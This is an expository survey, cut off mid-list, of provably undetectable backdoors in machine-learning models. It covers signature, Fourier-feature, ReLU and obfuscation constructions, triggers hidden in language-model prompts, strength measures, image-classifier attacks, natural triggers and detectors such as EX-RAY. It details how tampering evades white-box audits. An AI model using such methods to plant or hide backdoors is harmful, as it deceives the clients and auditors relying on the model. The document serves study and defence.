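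Suppose one feature has ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.1, so its value is cos(0.2π), or about 0.81, and suppose ⟨g, k⟩ = 7.5. When the attacker adds k to x, the sum rises to 7.6 and the angle grows by 2π × 7.5 = 15π. Seven full turns account for 14π and don't change the cosine, so the remaining π reverses its sign. The feature is now cos(15.2π), or about −0.81.

Every feature changes sign in this way, whatever its half-integer, so the weighted sum also changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The inner products are only approximately half-integers, which introduces small errors. At 7.51 instead of 7.5, for example, the feature above would be −0.77. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the original weighted sum is not extremely close to zero. In a clean network, ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is no more likely to be near a half-integer than near any other value, so adding k shifts the cosines by unrelated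 amounts and changes the sum haphazardly instead of reversing its sign.

### Why the altered weights look random

For the backdoor to be undetectable, weights with this half-integer property must be hard to tell from ordinary normal draws. The proof assumes the hardness of continuous learning with errors (CLWE), a problem that Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of d standard normal draws. In one case, z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the other case,

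z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a scaling factor of at least 2√d, e is a little normally distributed noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two cases apart.

Keeping only the vectors y whose z is close to ½ connects CLWE to the backdoor. In the first case z is unrelated to y, so the remaining vectors are ordinary normal draws. In the second case they all have γ⟨y, s⟩ close to a half-integer, which makes them backdoored weights with the key k = γs. An algorithm that distinguished backdoored weights from clean ones would therefore solve CLWE.

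The proof then extends this result from the weights to the finished classifier. Anyone with an efficient detector for backdoored classifiers could take a set of vectors that might be clean or backdoored, use them as the first layer, train the output weights honestly and run the detector on the classifier. This would again solve CLWE. The argument works for any way of training the output weights, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples, and holds even if the detector has the training data.

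The attacker can keep the change to the input small by confining the pattern to a few coordinates and drawing the others normally, so that the key alters only those few. For any fixed ε > 0, about d^ε of the d coordinates are enough.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a supplier could prove that it ran the client's chosen algorithm on the client's chosen data and still deliver a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, require a proof that the supplier sampled them correctly, or have several servers generate them jointly. These defences assume a standardised training algorithm, so they do not help a client who hires the supplier for its expertise in designing one.

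### Why spectral tests miss the pattern

A spectral test measures how much a set of vectors varies in each direction to find a direction that stands out. Along the secret direction, the backdoored weight vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, a distribution called "Gaussian pancakes". If the key covers 10 coordinates, γ is 2√10, or about 6.3, and the layers are about 1/γ = 0.16 apart. The number of vectors in each layer follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Because the gaps between layers are so small compared with the width of this curve, the variance along the secret direction is almost exactly 1, the same as in every other direction.

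The layers are visible only from almost exactly the right direction. A small tilt blurs neighbouring layers together, and a high-dimensional space has too many directions to try. If CLWE is hard, spectral tests must fail, because one that worked would be an efficient algorithm for CLWE. Evidence that does not depend on this assumption comes from closely related problems, for which earlier researchers proved that algorithms limited to querying averages over the data would need more than polynomial effort.

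### What one leaked input gives away

This backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who obtains an input together with its triggered version can subtract one from the other to get k, and then add k to any other input. A defender who gets k this way can also test for the backdoor by computing ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ for every hidden unit. In a clean network the fractional parts of these values would be scattered between 0 and 1, so if they all lie close to ½, someone has almost certainly planted the key.

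A leaked input from the signature construction reveals much less, because its signature is valid for only one message. Changing w or y makes the check fail, and signing the new message requires the signing key.

### A working implementation

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine backdoor with standard scientific Python libraries. Their main test used inputs with 64 coordinates, a key covering 10 of them, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. On ordinary inputs, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean model was 68.4% accurate. Adding the real key changed 86.9% of the predictions, while adding a random fake key changed 48.9%, which is about the rate expected by chance.

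In theory, the flip rate should be close to 100%. Collins and colleagues attribute the shortfall to their tolerance, which let the inner products lie up to about 0.1 from a half-integer, so errors added up across 1,200 features. With a tolerance of 0.001, the real key changed at least 99.8% of the predictions, and the fake key still changed about half.

They then ran six statistical tests. Two compared the weights with a normal distribution, one searched the weights for unusual directions of variance, and three compared the outputs of the backdoored model with those of a clean one. None found a significant difference at the 5% level. Collins and colleagues repeated one weight test and one output test in ten settings, with keys covering between 7.8% and 50% of the coordinates. They found no trend toward larger keys being easier to detect, though they had expected one.

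These results are weaker evidence of undetectability than they may appear. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues compared two clean models and again found no significant difference. This shows only that the tests do not raise false alarms. Showing that they are sensitive would require checking that they detect a cruder backdoor. In addition, none of the six tests searches for a layered direction, and Collins and colleagues did not try a detector that chooses its queries based on earlier answers.

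The models were also small, with at most 128 coordinates and keys covering at most 40. CLWE is supposed to become hard as the dimension grows, but Collins and colleagues say their results don't show that it is hard at these sizes. The implementation does confirm that the mechanism works and that an attacker needs no special cryptographic software. Collins and colleagues also note a practical risk for the attacker, which is that the same offset k may appear repeatedly if the operator logs inputs.

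### A hidden direction in a ReLU network

The third construction hides a different pattern in a network whose hidden units compute ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The first layer is again random, and the network outputs +1 if the average of its hidden units exceeds a threshold.

In clean training, the vectors gᵢ vary equally in every direction. The attacker instead draws them from a normal distribution with covariance

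I + θννᵀ,

which has variance 1 in every direction except the secret direction ν, where the variance is 1 + θ. The vector ν has length 1 and few non-zero coordinates. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds a multiple λν to the input. This makes the values of ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ vary more, and since ReLU discards the negative ones, the average rises. The backdoor works in one direction only, turning −1 into +1.

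If ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ has standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU is σ/√(2π). For an ordinary input of length 1, this is about 0.40. Let θ = 0.5 and λ = 3, and take an input at right angles to ν. The shift raises the variance to 1 + 9 × 1.5 = 14.5 and the average to about 1.52. But the same shift would raise the average to about 1.26 in a clean network, because the input is longer. With a threshold near 0.40, the shift would change the answer in both networks, so in this example the planted direction adds little to an existing weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise the construction, which they present to show that their approach is not specific to cosines.

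A spectral test looks for directions with extra variance, so the attacker has to keep θ small. If the network has as many hidden units as input coordinates, chance alone makes the measured variance of clean weights range from nearly 0 to about 4, depending on the direction. A true variance of 1.5 therefore does not stand out. Someone who checked every direction with few non-zero coordinates could find ν, but there are too many to check.

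Detecting such a direction is called sparse PCA, after principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions of high variance. Its hardness follows from that of another problem, planted clique, which starts with a random network of n points where each pair is connected with probability one half. The task is to determine whether someone has also picked k of the points and connected them all to one another. In a random network of a million points, the largest fully connected group that arises by chance has a few dozen members, so an exhaustive search would reveal a planted group of several hundred. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the planted group when k grows more slowly than √n.

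### Backdoors in obfuscated models

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, show that it can if the supplier obfuscates every model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and give the same output for every input.

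The supplier converts the trained network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest supplier adds a backdoor just before obfuscating the circuit. The altered circuit gives the attacker's chosen output if the low-order bits of the input contain a secret seed s and a valid signature of the rest of the input. The circuit stores G(s) instead of s, where G is a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a seed of ℓ bits into 2ℓ bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits.

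The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor goes in three steps:

1. Replace the stored value G(s) with a truly random string of 2ℓ bits. No efficient detector can notice, since the outputs of G look random.
2. There are 2^ℓ seeds but 2^2ℓ strings of that length, so the probability that any seed produces the random string is at most 2^−ℓ. Almost certainly, then, no input can pass the check, and the altered circuit gives the same outputs as the clean one.
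3. By the guarantee of the obfuscation, no efficient detector can tell these two circuits apart once they are obfuscated.

The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. With the seed alone, anyone who saw one triggered input could copy the seed into others.

This seems to conflict with Goldwasser and colleagues, who considered obfuscation and judged its guarantees too weak for white-box undetectability. The conclusions differ because Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind clean models produced by natural training procedures, which do not obfuscate anything, whereas Kalavasis and colleagues compare the backdoored model with honest models that are themselves obfuscated. They argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and training data. But if most suppliers do not obfuscate their models, a platform that screens uploads would immediately see that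 an obfuscated model is unusual, even though it could not tell whether the model contained a backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as inefficient and far from practical, and the honest models as contrived. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own work purely theoretical.

Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the idea to language models. Because text has no low-order bits to alter, they hide the seed in the wording of the prompt, for example in a pattern of deliberate typing errors. They assume that a suitable method of hiding messages in text exists, and they do not achieve non-replicability. Draguns and colleagues (2024) also use cryptography to build backdoors into language models, designed so that a defender who has the weights but not the trigger cannot elicit the hidden behaviour.

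### How secure the assumptions are

All of these proofs are conditional, and the conditions differ in strength.

| Construction | Clean reference | Hides from | Can an observer copy the trigger? | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any training algorithm | Black-box tests | No | Inverting one-way functions |
| Fourier features | Random Fourier features | White-box tests | Yes | Approximate lattice problems |
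| ReLU features | A simple random ReLU network | White-box tests | Yes | Planted clique |
| Obfuscation | Any training algorithm, followed by obfuscation | White-box tests | No | Inverting one-way functions and breaking the obfuscation |

The signature construction requires the weakest assumption, which is that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and secure digital signatures cannot exist without them.

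The hardness of CLWE is based on two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the length of the shortest step between two grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short, independent steps. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for both problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones. Later work, which Collins and colleagues summarise, removed the need for a quantum computer. The planted clique assumption has no comparable support, because it concerns only random networks and nobody has derived it from the hardness of a worst case.

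Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle P versus NP, which remains open. Two events in 2026 raise the question of whether the assumptions still hold.

In October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that certain problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, so the refutation does not contradict their assumptions. An algorithm can be much faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial. For example, researchers have long known an algorithm for planted clique that takes about n^(log n) steps, which is consistent with the assumption.

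In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A few months earlier, Bogdanov and colleagues had written that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic method and were not expected to. Both companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Lattice problems are the main foundation of post-quantum cryptography, so the announcement gives no reason to doubt that CLWE is hard. If the weaknesses affect some signature schemes, an attacker could build the signature backdoor with one they don't affect.

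Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot yet check this in detail. The companies also say the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. Lattice results matter more to the Fourier-feature backdoor than the December weaknesses do, because a fast enough algorithm for the underlying lattice problems would remove the basis of its proof.

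## How far the proofs reach and what power a secret key adds

The cryptographic constructions show that a supplier can hide tampering. They don't settle whether the hidden key is worth having, because anyone can search the same model for ordinary adversarial examples. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues claim four differences between their backdoors and adversarial examples that arise naturally:

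- The backdoors can exist where honest training would leave no adversarial examples at all.
- Only someone with a secret key can use them.
- They survive a check that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, if the supplier can tamper with the random numbers.
- They need smaller changes to the input.

### Robust models and small changes

The claim about honest training starts from a hypothetical algorithm that always produces a robust classifier, meaning one without adversarial examples. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in that classifier, the backdoored version would have an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness, even for training methods that nobody has invented yet.

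The signature backdoor fits this argument well, because an attacker can add it to any classifier, however robust. But only auditors who cannot read the weights will miss it. To fool auditors who can, the attacker needs a type of model that is robust and can also carry a white-box backdoor, and it is doubtful that the network of random Fourier features qualifies.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the Fourier network than the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and do not describe the attack, but a short calculation makes it plausible. Each hidden unit takes the cosine of 2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b), where the entries of g are standard normal draws. Adding 1 to a single input coordinate changes ⟨g, x⟩ by one entry of g. Since the cosine completes a full cycle when ⟨g, x⟩ changes by 1, a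 standard normal shift leaves each unit at an almost random point in its cycle. The network's output then depends little on its earlier value, and its sign should flip about half the time.

An outsider who tries a few coordinates one at a time should therefore soon find one where a shift of length 1 changes the answer. By comparison, a ten-coordinate key has a length of about 6.3. The experiment by Collins and colleagues is consistent with this, since a random fake key changed about half of the predictions.

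Honestly trained Fourier networks must have the same adversarial examples as backdoored ones. Otherwise, an efficient attack that worked only on backdoored networks could be used to detect them, which the proof rules out. The backdoor therefore does not make a robust model fragile.

The claim that the key allows smaller changes relies on a comparison with a general result about high-dimensional geometry. If inputs are random strings of d bits and a classifier gives both answers reasonably often, then almost every input can be given the other answer by changing at most about √d bits. Someone with the Fourier key needs to change only about d^ε coordinates, for any fixed ε > 0. With d = 10,000 and ε = ¼, that is 10 coordinates instead of 100. But the geometric result only limits how many changes such classifiers can require, and a particular classifier can be far more fragile, as in the Fourier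 network, where changing one coordinate is often enough.

The key still gives its holder an advantage. It is a single offset that flips the classification of nearly every input, so the holder can prepare a triggered input without running the model. Outsiders have to test their guesses on the model, which a loan applicant with no access to the bank's classifier cannot do. They also could not efficiently find such an offset in a backdoored network unless the same search also succeeded on clean ones.

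The claim about verified training holds for the Fourier network because the attacker changes only the random numbers. It does not hold for attackers who edit a finished model, since the delivered weights would no longer match what the agreed algorithm produces.

### Measuring what the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues include the comparison with outsiders in their definition of a backdoor. Their construction concerns a less familiar kind of adversarial example. The usual kind exploits a model that is too sensitive to small changes, but here the model is too insensitive and gives nearly equal outputs for two distant inputs. Neither input needs to be misclassified.

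Call the model M and the key z. The key holder turns an input x into x + z. Backdoor strength is the ratio

(smallest ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ that an efficient outsider can achieve, for any pair x, x′) ÷ (largest ‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ over all inputs x),

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. A ratio above 1 means that the key holder's worst pair is better than the outsider's best.

The models have the form M(x) = g(Ax), with three constraints:

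- **A frozen random first layer.** A is a table of m rows and n columns filled with standard normal draws, and training never changes it. It compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m. Such layers roughly preserve the distances between data points, which makes them a cheap way to shrink data.
- **Later layers that neither stretch nor squash much.** For some positive constants α and β, the rest of the network satisfies α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v. Training may otherwise shape these layers freely.
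- **Whole-number inputs from a limited range**, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The constraint on later layers keeps the outsider from finding a weakness in them. Since g cannot bring distinct points much closer together, two inputs with nearly equal outputs must already have nearly equal values after the first layer. The security proof therefore only has to cover A.

The key z is a random list of n entries, each +1 or −1. The attacker draws the rows of A from the normal distribution, conditioned on every entry of Az being extremely close to zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input barely changes the input to the later layers. The rest of training is unchanged, so verifying it does not rule out this backdoor, just as with the Fourier one, unless someone also checks the random numbers.

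### An example with 10,000 inputs

Take n = 10,000 and m = 100. For a sign vector chosen without regard to A, the entries of Az are typically around √n = 100. The best known polynomial-time search for a good sign vector brings them down to around √m = 10. For the hidden vector they are around

√n / 2^(n/m) = 100 / 2^100 ≈ 10^−28.

Ignoring lower-order factors, the theorem gives the backdoor a strength of 2^(n/m) = 2^100, or about 10^30. The total variation distance between the backdoored models and honest ones is about √(m/n) = 0.1. A detector shown one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, would therefore guess right at most 55% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Stronger compression, meaning a smaller m, makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

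Some of the ignored factors matter in deep networks. The full formula also divides the strength by roughly √(nm), here 1,000, and by how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, usually to 1% of their size. Each such layer can divide the guaranteed strength by 100. Ten layers would reduce it from 10^27 to about 10^7, and fourteen would eliminate the guarantee for these values of m and n. The real strength may be higher, since the formula gives a worst-case bound.

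### Why the hidden vector leaves so little trace

This example has 2^10,000 sign vectors. Each makes a given entry of Az that small with probability about 2^−100, and all 100 entries with probability about 2^−10,000. An ordinary random matrix should therefore have roughly one such vector by chance, and many if the attacker accepts entries larger by a constant factor.

The attacker's procedure gives more weight to matrices that contain more suitable vectors. If N(A) is the number of suitable vectors in A, the backdoored distribution equals the honest one multiplied by N(A) and rescaled. If every matrix contained the same number, the two distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies so little between matrices that the distance between the distributions is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

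A simple test gets close to this limit. An auditor can square every entry of A and add up the squares. In the example, an honest matrix has a million entries and an average total of 1,000,000. Forcing each row to be nearly perpendicular to z lowers that row's expected total by about 1, so the backdoored average is 999,900. The total also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, so a difference of 100 is too small to detect in a single model. An auditor would need around 800 independently generated models from the same supplier for the gap to reach two standard errors.

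Unlike Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee for the Fourier network, this one holds against detectors with unlimited computing power. But it is weaker against efficient tests, which can partly exploit the small advantage it leaves. For the Fourier network, under its lattice assumption, every efficient test has only a negligible advantage.

### The same pairs exist in honest models

Honest and backdoored models are statistically so close that nearly all honest models of this type also contain pairs of distant inputs with almost equal outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find these pairs unless it can also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. An outsider with unlimited time could find the hidden vector by trying every possibility, and the key would then offer no advantage.

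Tampering with these models therefore gives one person knowledge of a weakness that honest models also have. The person gains extra power from this, even though an auditor cannot reliably tell whether a model was tampered with.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the same power could be used to prove ownership. The trainer publishes z, and anyone can run the model on z and on an input of all zeros to check that the outputs are nearly equal.

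How much harm this power could do is less clear. Adding z changes each pixel by one brightness level out of 256, which a person would not notice, and a good model should give nearly the same output for both images. The effect becomes undesirable only when the attacker adds a large enough multiple of z that the picture looks different but the output hardly changes. The key gives only one pattern and its multiples, so its holder cannot use it to make a picture of a boot match a chosen picture of a shirt. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that pairs of visibly different pictures with nearly the same output could cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems, and they leave stronger forms of control as an open question.

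The constraints also exclude most ordinary classifiers. The network may not compress its data again after the first layer, but an image classifier usually has to end with a few numbers, one per class. For their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues instead built an embedding model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers and gives similar pictures similar lists. They used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes. A simple classifier that took the embeddings as input was about 89% accurate.

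The theorem mostly does not cover that demonstration. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8. In a separate test with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 outputs, the hidden vector gave an output of length 1.6 to 3.3 × 10^−10, while the best search algorithm reached only 0.03 to 0.13. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at about 10^9. Untampered matrices of that size would almost never have such an extreme vector, so an exhaustive search could expose the tampering. It is an open question whether an efficient test could do so.

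### A backdoor in ordinary image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues extend the guarantee to models more like the ones people download. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, starts from a finished image classifier and changes only the fully connected layers at the end, which turn extracted features into an answer. It adds a signal to these layers along a secret direction, and random noise to mask the signal. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that pushes the features along the secret direction.

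The reference model is the original classifier with the noise but without the signal. Telling it apart from the backdoored model is a form of sparse PCA, the problem on which the 2022 construction for ReLU networks is based. If that problem is as hard as researchers believe, the advantage of every efficient detector shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, although the proof does not establish how fast.

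The experiments covered three kinds of network and three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs. "Trigger success" is the share of images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success, original | Trigger success, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
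| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2 | 74.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 1.8 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 18.6 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | Small convolutional | 91.1 | 85.2 | 28.6 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 0.9 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional | 88.7 | 80.8 | 11.6 | 75.0 |
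| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 2.8 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 1.2 | 70.8 |

The attack succeeded on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images but was less reliable elsewhere. On traffic signs, the success rate had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points across runs. The loss of accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 9.1 points.

The comparison with the original classifier shows that the edit makes this trigger far more effective, but it does not measure the backdoor's strength, because Choudhary and colleagues optimised the trigger for the attack. An outsider would instead optimise a pattern directly against the original classifier, with the same limit of 24 brightness levels per pixel. Choudhary and colleagues do not report how well such a pattern would work, so the key holder's advantage remains unknown.

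Choudhary and colleagues also ran three detectors that use trigger inversion, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. A detector's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of reference models it flags, so 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The mean was 0.12, but this overstates the detectors' performance because Choudhary and colleagues ignore the sign, so a detector that flags more reference models than backdoored ones still scores above zero. With the signs kept, the mean is about 0.05. FeatureRE flagged either every model or none in eight of the nine settings. Each setting had only ten pairs of models, so flagging one more model changes that setting's advantage by 0.1.

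Further training did not reliably remove the backdoor. After 20 passes over a small set of clean images, its success rate for ResNet-18 on house numbers fell from 80.4% to 3.1%, but two of the CIFAR-10 networks stayed above 99%.

### Is a noisy copy a fair reference?

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a copy of the original with noise added, and that ordinary training does not produce such models. A proof that nobody can distinguish the two is therefore weak evidence that the backdoored model looks like a normally trained one.

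Choudhary and colleagues anticipate the objection by requiring only that a reference model behave cleanly, however unusual its weights. The noisy copy agreed with the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, so a sound detector would have to accept it. If the detector cannot distinguish that copy from the backdoored model, it must accept the backdoored model too.

This reply works against a detector that must never flag a clean model. A platform that screens uploads could instead reject every model that shows signs of random noise added to its final layers. If honest publishers rarely add such noise, the platform would wrongly reject only a few harmless models.

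The platform can learn even more when the original weights are public, as they often are for popular models. Subtracting the original weights from the uploaded ones would show that someone had changed only the final layers. This would not prove malice, since honest users also adjust final layers, but it would justify asking the publisher for an explanation.

The proof covers an auditor who knows the original weights. Subtracting them leaves either pure noise or noise plus a signal, and telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem. But with the settings used in the experiments, the signal seems far too strong for that problem to be hard.

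In ResNet-18, the variance of the signal is roughly 9,000 to 26,000 times the variance of the noise in any one direction. Each changed column of weights has 512 coordinates, so the total noise variance is about 512 on the same scale, compared with at least 9,000 for the signal. About 95% of the difference from the original weights would therefore lie along the secret direction. The changes to the columns would nearly all point the same way or exactly opposite, whereas pure noise would point in unrelated directions. Standard principal component analysis should detect this easily. None of the experiments by Choudhary and colleagues tests a detector that compares the changed weights with the originals.

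Choudhary and colleagues' hardness assumption requires the signal to become vanishingly small relative to a threshold as the layers grow. For ResNet-18, the signal is more than 400 times the threshold. They observe that the ratio of signal to sparsity does not rise with layer width and call this compatible with the assumption, but it does not show that the signal shrinks relative to the threshold.

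The backdoored ResNet-18 models also lost between 7 and 9 points of accuracy, while the noisy copies stayed within about 0.2 points of the original. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so models that no efficient test can distinguish should not differ by this much. The vision transformers lost much less, so accuracy alone would be a poor guide for them.

The theorem applies to wide layers with a weak enough signal, whereas the experiments show that three existing detectors, none of which uses the original weights, fail on an attack with a strong signal. Nobody has yet shown a practical attack of this kind that meets the theorem's conditions and also evades detectors in experiments.

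### Amplifying a direction that the network already has

An attacker who trained the original classifier can keep its weights secret, so the auditor cannot subtract them from the weights of the delivered model. Eggen and colleagues study this situation, in which a client pays a company to train a model and receives only the finished model.

Choudhary and colleagues add a signal along a direction chosen at random, whereas Eggen and colleagues use a direction the network has already learned. Any network that distinguishes two classes must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal activity leads from one class to the other. A linear classifier trained on that activity can find this direction. Eggen and colleagues' attack strengthens the network's response along it, then optimises a faint change to the input image that moves the image's representation the same way. Of the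 network's weights, the attack changes only those in the output layer.

The 16 tests, eight with ResNet-18 and eight with a vision transformer, used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The trigger moved 85% to 100% of images from the source class to the target class in the backdoored models, and 0% to 96% in the corresponding clean models. The average success rate was 53% in the clean models and 93% in the backdoored ones, but the increase varied widely between tests. In the vision transformer, the edit raised the success rate from 91% to 95% for turning cars into trucks, and from 0% to 89% for turning basophils into eosinophils, two types of white blood cell.

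In the car and truck case, the attacker has mostly found an existing weakness and strengthened it a little. In the blood cell case, the edit accounts for nearly all of the effect. As with Sparse Backdoor, these figures don't measure backdoor strength, because they don't show how well an outsider could do with a trigger optimised against the clean model. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, but ResNet-18 lost 9 points in one test on tissue images. Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors.

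Eggen and colleagues treat detecting the backdoor as deciding whether the weights came from honest training alone or from honest training plus an amplified direction. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can decide this for some settings. Their main reason is that honest training also makes some directions stand out, so a detector looking for unusually strong ones would often flag ordinary learned features. They do not know how strong the amplification can be before this stops hiding the backdoor.

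The sparse PCA proof does not apply here, because it relies on a random direction that is hard to find. In this case, an auditor can estimate the direction by training a similar linear classifier on the suspect network. Eggen and colleagues assume the auditor knows the direction and still expect the test to fail, because the auditor does not know how strong the response would have been without tampering.

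A set of clean models could supply that missing figure, but the conjecture assumes that the auditor lacks the data, computing power or expertise to train any. That may be realistic for a client with no access to the training data. However, the networks in these experiments needed only five passes of fine-tuning on public datasets, so an auditor could have trained several clean ones and measured how strongly each responded along the same direction.

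## Triggers found in models that nobody tampered with

Several research groups have searched untampered models with tools designed to find planted triggers, and they usually found triggers that worked. An auditor who trains clean models for comparison should expect to find working triggers in them too.

### Natural counterparts of planted triggers

Tao and colleagues ran the broadest search, downloading 56 models: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled programs. They looked in clean models for triggers of the same forms as those in 20 published backdoor attacks.

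Tao and colleagues' definition requires that a human would still recognise the altered input, which a program cannot check. They therefore limit how much the trigger may change the input, using a measure that suits the attack. The measure is the number of changed pixels for a patch, the largest change to any pixel for a faint overlay, and the distance between features that another network extracts from the original and altered images for a colour filter. They search for triggers with a form of trigger inversion that adds a penalty which rises steeply near the limit. They first confirmed that this search recovers planted triggers from backdoored models.

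They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse found only 24 and the best older scanner found 65, all of them patches. The table shows some of the results for 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each figure is the highest success rate in each classifier, averaged over the 20. Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Form of trigger | What it does to the image | Average success (%) |
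|---|---|---|
| Composite | Replaces half of it with part of another image | 99.95 |
| Invisible | Makes a faint change everywhere | 95.5 |
| Patch | Covers a small area with a fixed pattern | 88.3 |
| Blend | Adds a semi-transparent overlay | 86.4 |
| Filter | Changes the colours and style | 68.0 |
| WaNet | Warps it slightly | 31.5 |

The composite result is weak evidence of a hidden flaw, because replacing half of a picture ought to affect the answer. The WaNet result is more informative, because WaNet was the only one of 11 image attacks for which Tao and colleagues found no natural counterpart. They suggest that WaNet's warping does not occur in real photographs. A warp that reliably changes a model's answer may therefore be better evidence of tampering than a patch with the same effect.

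The other nine of the 20 attacks target text. Some of these rephrase whole sentences, but the searches for natural triggers in text covered only inserted words. For the rephrasing attacks, the claim that most of the 20 attacks have natural counterparts therefore rests partly on analogy.

Tao and colleagues also conclude that clean models are often more vulnerable than backdoored ones, because natural triggers are smaller, like the patch in the clean VGG16. But they counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart, which nearly guaranteed this result. The search is also designed to find small patches, while an attacker may have no reason to make a trigger small.

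### False alarms in a trojan-finding competition

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied how natural triggers affect a scanner's error rate, using models from TrojAI, the US government's backdoor-detection programme. TrojAI's second round had 552 clean and 552 backdoored image classifiers. Liu, Shen and colleagues report that up to 40% of the clean ones had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

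In one clean model trained to classify artificial traffic signs, two of the classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS, a scanner based on trigger inversion, found a small patch that made the model classify one sign as the other. The patch resembled the target sign's symbol, so ABS had reported the difference between the two signs as a backdoor.

The 40% figure depends on the scanner's limit on trigger size. With a limit of 900 pixels, ABS falsely reported patch triggers in 218 of the 552 clean models, or 39.5%. Some planted patches in that round covered 3,200 pixels, and with a limit of 3,200, ABS flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

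Newer detectors also flag models that nobody tampered with. In the experiments in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), one detector flagged 12 of 48 clean models. The automatic repair that followed lowered the accuracy of those 12 by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

### How EX-RAY tests a trigger

EX-RAY is an additional check on triggers that a scanner has already found. It assumes that a natural trigger consists of features that already separate the victim class from the target class, whereas a planted trigger brings in something unrelated. Suppose a trigger turns images of class V into class T. The test then has five steps:

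1. Choose a late layer of the network and record its activity on clean images of V and T.
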